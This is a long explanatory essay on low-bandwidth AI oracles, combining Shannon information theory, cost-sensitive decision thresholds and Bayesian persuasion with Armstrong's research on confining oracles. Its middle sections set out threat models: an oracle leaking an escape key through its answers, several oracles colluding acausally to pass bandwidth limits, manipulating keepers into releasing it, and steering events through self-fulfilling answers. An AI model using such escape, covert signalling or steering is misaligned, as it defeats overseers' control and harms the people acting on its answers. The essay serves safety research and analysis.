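# Yes/No Answers and Risk Scores That Decide High-Stakes Choices, and What They Mean for Low-Bandwidth AI Oracles

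## What a one-bit answer is and how it becomes a decision

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Some researchers have proposed confining very capable systems to this role, and some would also limit the oracle to very short answers, such as "yes" or "no", because they think so little information can do little harm. One objection is that governments, courts and banks already make high-stakes decisions based on answers that short. The dispute is partly about how much information an answer carries, which can be measured exactly, and partly about what people do with the answer.

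A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug or refuse it. Suppose its staff give an oracle the whole file on a drug, which may cover several thousand patients and years of trials, ask whether the drug works, and get back one word. Regulators already reduce that much evidence to a yes or no, but by steps that anyone can inspect. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) describes the standard procedure. Statisticians take the average difference between treated patients and patients on a placebo, convert it into a single number, and count the drug as effective if that number exceeds a critical value.

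The one-word answer can be wrong in two ways. A mistaken "yes" leads the regulator to approve a drug that does not work, which is a false alarm (a Type I error or false positive). A mistaken "no" keeps a drug that works from the people who need it, which is a miss (a Type II error or false negative).

### How much information a yes or no carries

In 1948 Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* proposed measuring information by the number of messages a sender could have chosen. A choice between two equally likely messages carries one bit, a word Shannon took from J. W. Tukey. Each doubling of the number of equally likely messages adds a bit, so a choice among sixteen carries four bits.

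The number of bits in a message doesn't depend on what it means or how important it is. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, on Shannon's theory, gives the example of a sender who can transmit either the full text of the King James Bible or the word "Yes". If the sender and receiver have agreed on these two messages beforehand, an electrical relay with two positions can select either one using one bit, without sending the text itself. A "yes" to a regulator's question works in much the same way, since it selects one of two responses that the regulator had ready before asking.

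One bit is also a ceiling, which many yes/no answers do not reach. For a question whose answer will be "yes" with probability p and "no" with probability q = 1 − p, Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* defines the entropy, the average amount of information in the answer, as

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q).

H is one bit when p is 0.5, falls as either answer becomes more likely, and reaches zero when the answer is certain. If the regulator's staff were already 90% sure that the oracle would answer "no", the answer would carry about 0.47 bits of information. At 99%, it would carry about 0.08 bits.

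These figures are averages over both possible answers. In the 90% case, the expected "no" carries only 0.15 bits, while the surprising "yes" carries 3.3. The one-bit limit applies to their average, weighted by how often each answer occurs. Weaver similarly warns that it is misleading, though often convenient, to say that a single message conveys one unit of information, because the unit describes the whole situation of choosing between two messages.

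An answer can be right most of the time and still carry no information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, points out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending will be correct more than 95% of the time. Its output has zero entropy because it always gives the same answer.

Bandwidth is how much information an AI system's output can carry, per answer or in total. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an oracle as a confined AI that people can interact with only through text messages, and it compares two settings. In one, the oracle may answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which carries at most 1.6 bits. In the other, it may give a probability to three significant figures, which carries just under ten bits if that means a choice among roughly a thousand values.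 Such a probability is a scalar output, meaning a single number, as are a credit score and a sales forecast. Scalars usually carry more information than a yes or no, but far less than a page of text.

The amount of information an oracle can transmit grows with the number of questions it answers. Ten yes/no answers can carry up to ten bits, enough to single out one message from 1,024, but they carry less if earlier answers make later ones predictable. Limiting the size of each answer therefore doesn't by itself limit the total.

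### How a probability becomes an action

In the drug example, the oracle could return the probability p that the drug works instead of a yes or no. The regulator still has only two actions, so it needs a rule for choosing between them based on p.

Let C1 be the cost of acting wrongly, here of approving a drug that does not work, and let C2 be the cost of wrongly not acting, here of refusing one that does. Both are measured against what the right decision would have given. If the regulator approves, there is a probability of 1 − p that the drug is useless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it refuses, the expected cost is p × C2. Approving is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, and rearranging that gives

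act when p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the score at which the decision switches from one action to the other. The usual reference for the formula in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan notes that the costs need not be money and could be lost time or the severity of an illness. Doctors have long used the same idea, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating.

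Suppose the disease is deadly and has no other treatment, so wrongly refusing the drug is nine times as bad as wrongly approving it. Then C1 is 1, C2 is 9, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the oracle returns 0.5, the expected cost is 0.5 for approving and 4.5 for refusing, so the regulator should approve. Now suppose the disease is mild and the drug's side effects are serious, so C1 is 9 and C2 is 1. The threshold is then 0.9. If the oracle again returns 0.5, the expected cost is 4.5 for approving and 0.5 for refusing, so the regulator should refuse, even though the evidence, the drug's chances and the oracle's output are the same as in the first case.

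Acting on the less likely possibility can therefore be rational. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is probably genuine. He supposes that declining an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, declining a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2%. The bank should then decline a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. At a 10% probability of fraud, it should approve the $100 payment and decline the $1,000 one.

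The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative harms of the two errors that would justify a given threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His threshold of 0.2 implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way.

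The rule is reliable only if two conditions hold. First, the score must be calibrated, so that about three in ten of the drugs scored 0.3 work. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula and warns that, when a model's probabilities are overconfident, a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees the expected error rates. An institution with a long enough record of past scores and outcomes can correct for this by moving its threshold. Second, each decision must stand alone. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, distinguish such decisions from those that share a fixed quota, such as the allocation of intensive-care beds. A hospital with a fixed number of beds admits the patients with the highest scores until the beds run out,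 so the cut-off is the score of the last patient admitted.

### Who chooses the threshold, the question and the actions

The oracle's probability doesn't determine C1 or C2. Somebody has to make a value judgement about how bad it is to approve a useless drug compared with withholding a good one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts, where evidence cannot settle the normative question of whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as "high risk". A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also suggest that some differences between lenient and severe judges come from preferring one kind of error over the other.

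Montazerhodjat and Lo tried to make this judgement explicit for drugs. By convention, trials cap the chance of passing an ineffective drug at 2.5%, whatever the disease. They instead used US data on the burden of disease to estimate how much harm each error does to health, then calculated the error rate that would minimise the expected harm. The result was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, much looser than the convention, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is stricter. Each percentage is the chance that an ineffective drug would pass its trial, so it is not a value of p and does not measure how likely any given drug is to work. But the figures fit the formula, in that weaker evidence is enough where missing an effective drug does more harm. They also depend on the harm estimates, and patients, drug companies and regulators could reasonably choose different ones.

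Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses the threshold. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms aim at accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. That threshold is right only if false alarms and misses are equally bad, an assumption that can enter a system this way without anyone having defended it. Flores and colleagues surveyed papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that at two of them, more than half the papers evaluating yes/no classifiers used accuracy as a measure.

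This matters more when the answer is a single word instead of a number. A regulator given a probability can apply its own threshold, but a "yes" or "no" depends on the threshold in the question, so the regulator has to word the question with the harm of each kind of error in mind. Suppose the drug for the deadly disease has a 0.3 chance of working, and the regulator, whose threshold is 0.1, asks whether the drug is more likely than not to work. The correct answer is "no", but refusing the drug for that reason would be a mistake by the regulator's own standard. It should have asked whether the probability exceeds 0.1, and the correct answer would have been "yes".

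People usually control both the wording of a question and the list of permitted answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, define a low-bandwidth oracle as one that must pick its answer from such a list, with a single yes/no question as the extreme case. They treat a question as the list together with the reward that the designers attach to each answer. For example, the list might be companies on a stock exchange, with a reward for naming the one whose shares do best over the following week. The institution separately chooses the list of actions it could take. A regulator might be able to approve, refuse or ask for another trial, but a yes/no answer can steer it towards at most two of those three options.

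An answer may also have no effect on the institution's decision. Take a regulator that starts at p = 0.5 and knows from experience that a "yes" from its oracle should raise this to 0.8 and a "no" should lower it to 0.2. With the same oracle and bandwidth, the effect of the answer depends on the regulator's threshold for approval. If the threshold is 0.5, the regulator will approve after a "yes" and refuse after a "no". If it is 0.1, the regulator will approve after either answer, and if it is 0.9, it will refuse after either.

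Institutional leverage is how much the outcome differs depending on which answer an institution receives. It is zero in the two cases where the regulator does the same thing whatever the answer. When the answer decides what the regulator does, leverage depends on the consequences of approval and refusal, including how many patients the decision affects. Someone can change the bandwidth of an answer without changing its institutional leverage, and vice versa.

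There are four main views about which features of this arrangement affect its safety. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that the narrow channel itself makes an oracle safer, because neither "yes" nor "no" is at all likely to get it released from confinement. A second view is that safety depends on how institutions act on the answer, so a one-word answer is as dangerous as the worst thing an institution will do on receiving it. Others care most about why the system gives the answer it does, and favour designs such as the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only in the random cases where nobody reads its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that such an oracle therefore has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. A fourth group holds that officials keep the decision whatever the machine's output. They can cite Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that algorithmic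 advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

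## The case that a narrow channel makes an oracle safe

The case for the narrow channel goes back at least to *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, a study of how people might control an oracle and still use it. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains the worry that an oracle much cleverer than its keepers could persuade one of them to release it, for instance by offering a world without poverty or disease, and so might not need to break out of its computer. Armstrong cites five informal games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI and the other player won $10 for refusing to let him out. Yudkowsky got out in three. These games are weak evidence about how trained staff would act with a lot at stake, but Yudkowsky was also a much weaker opponent than the systems Armstrong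 had in mind.

At that stage, Armstrong proposed throttling the output. He argued that an oracle that could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would take considerably longer to manipulate anyone. He acknowledged that more answers give the oracle more chances to pass on a secret message, and that throttling doesn't prevent it from manipulating people through the content of its answers. By 2017 he was making the stronger claim that an oracle cannot escape through a short enough answer.

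### The escape model

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early version of the paper he revised with O'Rourke in 2018, Armstrong (2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its goal is to escape, and some argument would convince its user, Alice, to let it out. If she does, the oracle collects the highest reward it can get. These assumptions let him set aside how capable such systems could become and how easily they could manipulate people, which nobody knows. He wants a design that stays safe however capable the oracle is.

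Nobody can write down the argument that would convince Alice, but a longer argument has a better chance of working. Armstrong therefore replaces the argument with a secret key, K, of unknown length. The oracle then only has to get K to an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees everything Alice sees, without having to persuade anyone. Eve has to be almost certain of the key, so a poor guess doesn't help the oracle.

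The defence is the list of permitted answers, L, which Alice writes herself. If K is |K| bits long, there are 2^|K| possible keys, and Armstrong requires

|L| ≪ 2^|K|,

which means that the list must be far shorter than the number of possible keys. Suppose K is 20 bits long, so there are about a million possible keys. An oracle that picks from a list of 1,000 companies conveys at most ten bits, which still leaves Eve with about a thousand candidates.

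In Armstrong and O'Rourke's revised version, at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would free it, and Alice has to make sure that no such output is on L. In the extreme case of a single yes/no question, she has only two outputs to check.

This argument doesn't depend on the oracle's motives or intelligence. A more intelligent oracle can think of better arguments but has no way to deliver them. Since no answer on the list lets it escape, the best it can do is earn Alice's reward, which she can offer for a correct answer. She can also read every possible answer before she asks the question, which she could never do if the oracle wrote free text.

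Alice doesn't know how long the list can be because she doesn't know the length of K, and Armstrong admits that there is no large list she could choose with confidence. He notes that the shortest dangerous message could be very small if the oracle's box is badly built and hackable, or huge if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptical outsiders who each have a veto. The safe number of bits therefore depends partly on who reads the answers and what they have the power to do.

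### Conditions on the reward and the question

An oracle that cared about later questions could get around the limit by leaking K one bit at a time. Armstrong therefore requires the reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle gives one answer, Alice gives the reward by the end of that episode, and the oracle cares about nothing that happens afterwards. He writes that there is no safety if this condition fails entirely.

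He also considers an oracle that cares very slightly about later episodes. His remedy is to make a leak expensive. Take the reward he suggests for a question about which company's shares will do best over a year:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company the oracle names, r(o) is that company's rank at the end of the year, and |L| is the number of companies on the list. With 11 companies, naming the best one pays 1, the second-best pays 0.9 and the worst pays 0. An oracle that knows the order and names the second-best company as a signal loses 0.1, so it won't do this for a future gain that it values at 0.01. But if two companies have equal prospects, naming either one pays the same on average, and the oracle can signal one bit for free. Armstrong accordingly advises Alice to avoid questions with several close candidates for the top answer. He also offers a starker reward,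 1/r(o), for users who mainly care about which company comes first. It pays 1 for the best company and 0.5 for the second, so it would make the same signal five times as costly.

Under *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced this work, a reader asked whether he was assuming that the AI would play nice. He replied that people give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can construct it to be episodic and train it that way if they need to. Commenters on *Contest* (2019), Armstrong's call for good questions to put to an oracle, raised the problem that a system that cares only about its own reward and one that cares equally about its copies' reward could behave almost identically in training. People who only watched the system's behaviour would struggle to tell which one they had. Alice can specify an episodic reward, but she can't easily check that the trained system cares about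 nothing else.

Since the reward is part of the question, Alice can base it on her own judgement and so ask about things she couldn't define. Armstrong imagines that she has a thousand research projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. She funds the one the oracle names and, for comparison, another drawn at random from the list, then rewards the oracle if she thinks its choice did better. An oracle that can predict her opinion can answer her question, even if she never defines success.

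Alice reads the answer and may act on it, so the answer can affect the thing it is about. Armstrong's test for whether this matters compares two situations. Write φ for the case in which the oracle gives no answer, and E for an expected value. Without any influence from the oracle, the top answer is

o* = argmax over o′ in L of E[R(o′) | φ],

which is the item with the highest expected reward if nobody hears anything. The question is top-answer-preserving if the same item also satisfies

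o* = argmax over o′ in L of E[R(o′) | o′],

where the expected reward for each item now assumes that the oracle has given that item as its answer.

Suppose the list has two companies, A and B, with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 if nobody hears the answer. If being named by the oracle would help either company a little, A might score 0.85 and B 0.4. A is still the top answer, so the question is top-answer-preserving. But if B is small and being named would attract many investors, B might score 0.9. The oracle would then name B and would probably be right, but only because it had named B.

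### Two safe lists can be unsafe together

If Alice wants an answer that is too long for any safe list, she may be tempted to split it between oracles. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, two oracles each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer by picking from a list of 2⁵ = 32 items. Suppose the shortest message that would free an oracle is 8 bits long. Neither answer can carry that message alone, but Alice reads both. Together the oracles select one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, as a single oracle with a 10-bit answer would, so the 8-bit message fits.

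Armstrong's 2017 version uses an example to explain why each oracle wouldn't just answer honestly. One of a hundred doors hides a prize, and the others hide traps. K is six bits long, so he treats a list of fewer than 32 items as safe. Alice asks Oracle 1 for the first digit of the right door's number and Oracle 2 for the second. Each picks from ten digits, which is enough to send three bits of K, so together they can send all six.

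The oracles can do this without communicating. If Oracle 2 suspects that Eve needs only a few more bits, it gains by sending them, because the complete key earns it the maximum reward. Oracle 1 can predict this, so it has a reason to send the first three bits. Both episodes are still running when Eve completes the key, because Alice needs both digits to open a door and can't reward either oracle until she has opened one.

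Armstrong solves this by changing the problem so that Alice can check each answer separately. If there are ten doors with ten more behind each, a sign behind the correct first door can confirm her choice. Alice asks Oracle 1 for the first door, goes through it, sees the sign and gives the oracle its full reward before she asks Oracle 2. Oracle 1 can't send all of K by choosing among ten doors, and its episode ends before anyone could add the missing bits, so it gains nothing by sending part of K. This works for questions that break into steps Alice can verify one at a time. A long series of yes/no answers has the same weakness as the hundred doors if she can only judge them all at the end.

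Armstrong later conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated oracle could defeat both of his designs. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, he names two ways this could happen. One is superrationality, in which an agent expects others who reason as it does to reach the same decision, and chooses accordingly. The other is acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. He says it is easy to sketch how a large number of low-bandwidth oracles would combine this way.

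A commenter on *Oracle paper* described one form the reasoning might take. An oracle that gives a dangerous answer could treat its choice as evidence that similar oracles before it chose the same. It would then think it more likely that one of them was already free and about to release it, even within a single episode. Nobody has shown that a trained system would reason like this, but Armstrong started from an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, so he can't dismiss the possibility as far-fetched.

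### The contest for good questions

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful to ask an oracle. He set aside $350 for the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle, $350 for the best one for a counterfactual oracle, and $300 for other interesting entries. He grants in the announcement that a low-bandwidth oracle's answer is a self-confirming prediction, but thinks having only a few possible answers limits the harm.

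According to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), two entrants shared the low-bandwidth prize. One of them, William_S, proposed using the oracle to criticise plans for building a safe AI. People would list possible lines of thought about what might be wrong with a plan, and the oracle would pick one. They would pick another at random, spend some time on both, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. The answer's only immediate effect is that people think about something, which makes this one of the safer uses. A later entrant with a similar proposal acknowledged that such a reward favours apparent insight over real insight.

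The other winner, Wei_Dai, proposed using the oracle to predict crime. The oracle would name a place on Earth and somewhere to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Police would search it and, if they found enough evidence, would search the suspects more intrusively. The oracle would get a larger reward for a more serious crime. Wei_Dai said this could implement "a minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to reduce the risk of human extinction.

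If each location is a ten-metre square, the Earth's surface has about five trillion of them, so the location alone takes about 42 bits, far more than one. Another entry would have the oracle predict where natural disasters will strike and name any combination of neighbourhoods to evacuate, which takes one bit per neighbourhood on the list. A list can therefore look modest to its author and still give the oracle an enormous number of possible answers.

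One entrant proposed finding the safe length by asking the oracle how few bits it would need to do significant harm if it were malevolent. The entrant argued that a truthful answer would set the limit, and that if the oracle lied, people would probably not want to read any of its answers. Alice would still have to work out whether it had lied.

Some of the most useful objections had little to do with escape. In one proposal, the oracle would choose up to seven elements or compounds, with a percentage for each. People would try to make a new material from this recipe and auction the rights to it, and the oracle's reward would rise with the price. One objection was that the oracle could earn a high reward by inventing something obviously very dangerous, because governments would bid against each other to keep rivals from getting it.

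Another proposal had the oracle pick the action with the best consequences from a list people had written, and judges would score the results later. A commenter imagined that a hostile AI was about to emerge and that one action on the list would stop it. In that case, the oracle might recommend a different action, because a hostile AI that took over could give the oracle the maximum reward.

### What "safe" means in the model

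In the auction example, the oracle stays in its box. The only disaster in Armstrong's model is that Eve learns the key or, in the revised version, that the oracle gets out. The model doesn't include the harm people might do by acting on an answer. If an oracle wrongly tells a drug regulator that a drug works and the regulator approves it, patients may suffer, but the oracle was safe by the model's definition.

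Armstrong partly answers this by arguing that an oracle that can't escape has no motive to lie if a correct answer earns it the highest reward. This argument applies only to questions whose answers Alice can check before the episode ends, and only if the oracle can't make its own answer correct. Armstrong himself warns that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by giving it as the answer, so that it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

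Armstrong demonstrates the problem with a small neural network that he trained to pick the most profitable company from a list of 14, drawn at random from 26. Average profit is 23 for company A, 22 for B, 21 for C and so on, with a standard deviation of 1. In one version of the task, naming a company changes its profit. A, C, E and so on gain 10, while B, D, F and so on lose 10.

Suppose the list includes B and C but not A. If nobody names a company, B will probably do best. But if the network names B, B's profit drops to about 12, so the answer is wrong. If it names C, C's profit rises to about 31, so the answer is right. Training therefore pushes the network towards companies that benefit from being its answer. The network did worse on this task than on one where its answers had no effect, which Armstrong attributes to the more complicated rule it had to learn.

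A choice from 14 companies carries less than four bits, and none of the possible answers could have freed the network. Yet each answer moved the named company's profit by ten standard deviations. Armstrong built that effect into the task, so the result doesn't show how common such effects are elsewhere. Heitzig (2026) raises a related concern in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, that when an oracle reports probabilities and several answers would each be correct once announced, any rule for choosing among them can be used to steer events.

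The narrow channel limits this kind of steering somewhat. One of Armstrong's sample questions for the contest asks which of his friends will surprise him most in the next fortnight. He argues that because he has so few friends to choose from, the oracle has only "three bits or so of optimisation power", and most of the thinking is his own.

This defence can be quantified. Suppose acting on an item picked at random from a list of n would lead to disaster with probability f. The expected number of disastrous items on the list is n × f, so the probability that the list contains at least one is at most n × f. Even an oracle trying to cause disaster can choose such an item only if it is on the list. If f is one in a million, the risk is at most eight in a million for a list of eight friends and one in a thousand for a list of a thousand companies.

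For a yes/no question n is 2, so the worst oracle can at most double the risk of serious harm from deciding by coin toss. That is strong protection if a coin toss would almost never do serious harm. But if tossing a coin to approve or refuse a drug would lead to serious harm three times in ten, the limit is six times in ten, even though the oracle sends only one bit.

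## The case that the stakes come from the institution, not the channel

How often a coin toss would do serious harm depends on what the institution does with each answer. Supporters of the second view hold that nobody can judge from an oracle's bandwidth how much harm its answers might do, because an institution can attach stakes of any size to a single bit.

Suppose a new drug has a 0.5 chance of working. Approving it is worth +B if it works and −B if it doesn't, and refusing it is worth nothing either way. Without further information, the expected value of approving is 0.5B − 0.5B = 0, the same as refusing. If the regulator follows a truthful oracle, it approves the drug only if the drug works, which is worth 0.5B on average. If the regulator follows an oracle that lies, it approves the drug only if the drug doesn't work, which is worth −0.5B on average, or B less than with the truthful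 oracle.

The lie costs B more than the truth, whether B is $100 or $1 billion, and the oracle sends one bit in both cases.

The lying oracle also sends the same amount of information as the truthful one. A regulator who knew it always lied could reverse every answer and do as well as with an honest oracle. The harm comes from misplaced trust, which Shannon's measure doesn't include.

The value of an oracle's answer is also not proportional to the information it carries. An oracle that is right nine times in ten, whether or not the drug works, is worth 0.4B to a regulator who follows it. That is 80% of the value of a perfect oracle, but the answer carries only 0.53 bits of information about the drug.

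### What a true answer is worth and what a false one costs

*The Value of Information in War*, an article on decision analysis, credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with the idea, proposed in 1966, of measuring the value of information by the expected gain from the better decisions it makes possible. The article gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy an umbrella when there is a 10% chance of heavy rain. Without an umbrella, the rain would ruin a $500 suit, so the expected loss is $50.

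Suppose the umbrella costs $20. With no forecast, the suit's owner should buy it, since $20 is less than $50. With a perfect forecast, the owner would buy it only if rain was coming, at an average cost of $2. The forecast is therefore worth $18.

If the suit costs $5,000, the owner should still buy the umbrella when there is no forecast, so a perfect forecast is still worth $18. But a false forecast of dry weather now costs the owner $5,000 instead of $500. The cost of playing safe limits the value of a true answer but not the damage from a false one. If acting wrongly costs C1 and wrongly not acting costs C2, a perfect answer is worth the smaller of (1 − p) × C1 and p × C2. An institution can therefore lose a great deal by trusting an oracle even when it has little to gain.

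### A gambler with a private wire

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) does tie money to bits. Its example is a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them. The teams are evenly matched and he gets even odds. If the wire never makes a mistake, he can bet all his money every time, and each one-bit result doubles it, so after N bets he will have 2^N times what he started with.

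If the wire is sometimes wrong, a gambler who keeps betting everything will eventually go broke. Let q be the chance that the wire is right and p the chance that it is wrong, and suppose he bets a fraction ℓ of his money each time. In the long run, the number of doublings per bet is

G = q log₂(1 + ℓ) + p log₂(1 − ℓ).

This growth rate is highest when ℓ = q − p, where it equals 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q, the rate at which the wire transmits information in Shannon's sense. If the wire is right nine times in ten, the gambler should bet 80% of his money each time, which gives about 0.53 doublings per bet, or growth of roughly 44%.

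The information rate limits how fast a gambler's money grows but not how much is at stake. If each correct answer doubles his money, ten correct answers turn $100 into $102,400 and $1 billion into about $1 trillion, provided someone will take the bets. Kelly writes that the winnings from a perfect wire "would depend only on how much he chose to bet".

Someone who starts with $1,000 and bets everything at even odds each time needs about 20 correct answers to reach $1 billion, so a narrow channel would slow down an oracle that was trying to make an obscure person powerful. But an institution that already has $1 billion can lose it all by betting on the first answer if that answer is wrong.

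The link between bits and money also depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings, so he should maximise his expected winnings on each bet. On average, a wire that is always right earns him $1 a week, and one that is right nine times in ten earns him 80 cents. If she let him bet $1 million a week, the second wire would earn him $800,000 without carrying any more information.

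Drug approval is closer to this case, because the number of patients sets the stakes and a good decision about one drug doesn't double the stakes of the next. Kelly warned against expecting the link to hold in general. He pointed out that the cost of an error usually depends on things outside the communication system, so the average cost can't be equated with Shannon's rate.

### The prosecutor and the judge

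So far the oracle has told the truth, lied or made random mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses an economic model to show how an adviser can also steer a decision without lying about what it found. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She regards the two mistakes as equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

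If the prosecutor provides no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. But the prosecutor chooses the investigation, for example by deciding which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him only to report the result honestly.

The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" result. The judge knows this and works out that a defendant with that result is guilty with probability 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

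The amount of information this takes is the judge's average uncertainty before the result minus her average uncertainty after it. At 30% guilty, her uncertainty starts at 0.88 bits. A "guilty" result, which she sees 60% of the time, leaves her with one full bit of uncertainty, and an "innocent" result leaves her with none. The investigation therefore gives her

0.88 − (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) ≈ 0.28 bits

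about guilt. The truthful investigation would have given her all 0.88 bits and led to half as many convictions.

The 0.28 bits the judge receives from the investigation do not make her more accurate. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have decided 70 correctly if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. Her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones. The investigation carries 0.28 bits whether a conviction means a fine or a life sentence.

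Limiting the prosecutor to one word wouldn't have helped. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a persuader can achieve with any set of signals, he can also achieve by recommending an action, which the receiver then follows. He therefore never needs more signals than the receiver has actions. If two messages would both lead the judge to convict, the prosecutor can replace them with a single message. Her belief on hearing it would be an average of two beliefs that each justify conviction, so it would justify conviction too.

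A narrow channel does constrain a persuader if it allows fewer messages than there are useful actions. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) studies this case for persuaders who can communicate only once. A yes/no channel would partly protect a regulator that could ask for another trial as well as approve or reject. When there are only two actions to choose between, a persuader gains nothing from having more than one bit.

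Some of the assumptions behind Kamenica and Gentzkow's result fit an oracle badly. The prosecutor has to commit publicly to an investigation and can't hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable where the law or a public register enforces it, as with drug trials, whose designs companies must submit to the FDA in advance. They also show that a persuader who can't commit this way can never gain more than one who can. An oracle that could lie would therefore do no better than the prosecutor against the same judge.

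That limit applies only if the judge understands how the signal works. In a review of this research, Kamenica (2019) describes its subject as decision makers who understand how information is generated and react to it rationally. Officials can't inspect a trained system's rule for answering the way the judge can inspect an investigation. If the judge wrongly believed the signal was always accurate, the prosecutor could return "guilty" every time and she would convict all 100 defendants, including the 70 innocent ones.

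The model also assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study what happens when they don't. One of their examples is a drug company that chooses which animal tests to run first. An economist applied the original model to persuasive AI in a forum post, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, which drew the objection that listing every possible state of the world is practically impossible in most cases. This is less of a problem for a question such as whether a defendant is guilty, which has only two states.

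### Formal and real authority

The judge could always acquit, whatever the prosecutor reported. The regulator could likewise ignore its oracle, so in one sense the oracle decides nothing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why the right to decide (formal authority) may not give someone effective control over the decision (real authority).

In their model, a boss and a subordinate are looking for a project. The boss learns the projects' payoffs with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends the one he likes best, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. She accepts his recommendation because some of the other projects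 are very bad and she can't tell which.

The subordinate therefore gets his way in (1 − E) × e of cases. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, that is 72% of cases, even though the boss can overrule him in any of them. An oracle that has read a drug's whole file could have the same kind of control over a regulator whose staff have read only a summary.

The boss can raise E by working harder. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of that work, is

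E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB,

so each extra point of probability that she finds out for herself is worth (1 − αe) × B/100 to her. If α and e are both 0.5, this is 0.75% of B. If both are 0.9, it is only 0.19%. The better informed the subordinate is, and the more she trusts his motives, the less she gains by checking.

Higher stakes push the other way. If B is ten times as large, checking is worth ten times as much, so an institution has more reason to investigate for itself when more depends on the oracle's answer. This gives some support to the view that officials keep control of important decisions. But investigating also takes time and staff. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss loses real control when she has too many decisions to make or must make them urgently. They give the example of external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after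 it arrives.

A short answer is harder to check. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the boss can verify immediately and for free, from soft information, which she can treat only as a suggestion. A bare "yes" is soft information. An oracle allowed to write a long report might use the report to manipulate the regulator, but it could also point to a miscounted death in a particular trial, which the staff could look up. Limiting the oracle to one word removes both possibilities, so the regulator must rely on its own investigation to catch a mistake.

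Deferring to the subordinate makes sense only if the subordinate's favourite project is good for the boss on average, as the model assumes. If an oracle worked against the regulator, following its advice would be a mistake. But the regulator has to act on its own estimate of α, which may be wrong.

### Where bandwidth does limit a persuader

Supporters of the narrow channel can reply that an institution makes many decisions, so a persuader with little bandwidth has to spread it over all of them. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, work out how much worse off this leaves the persuader.

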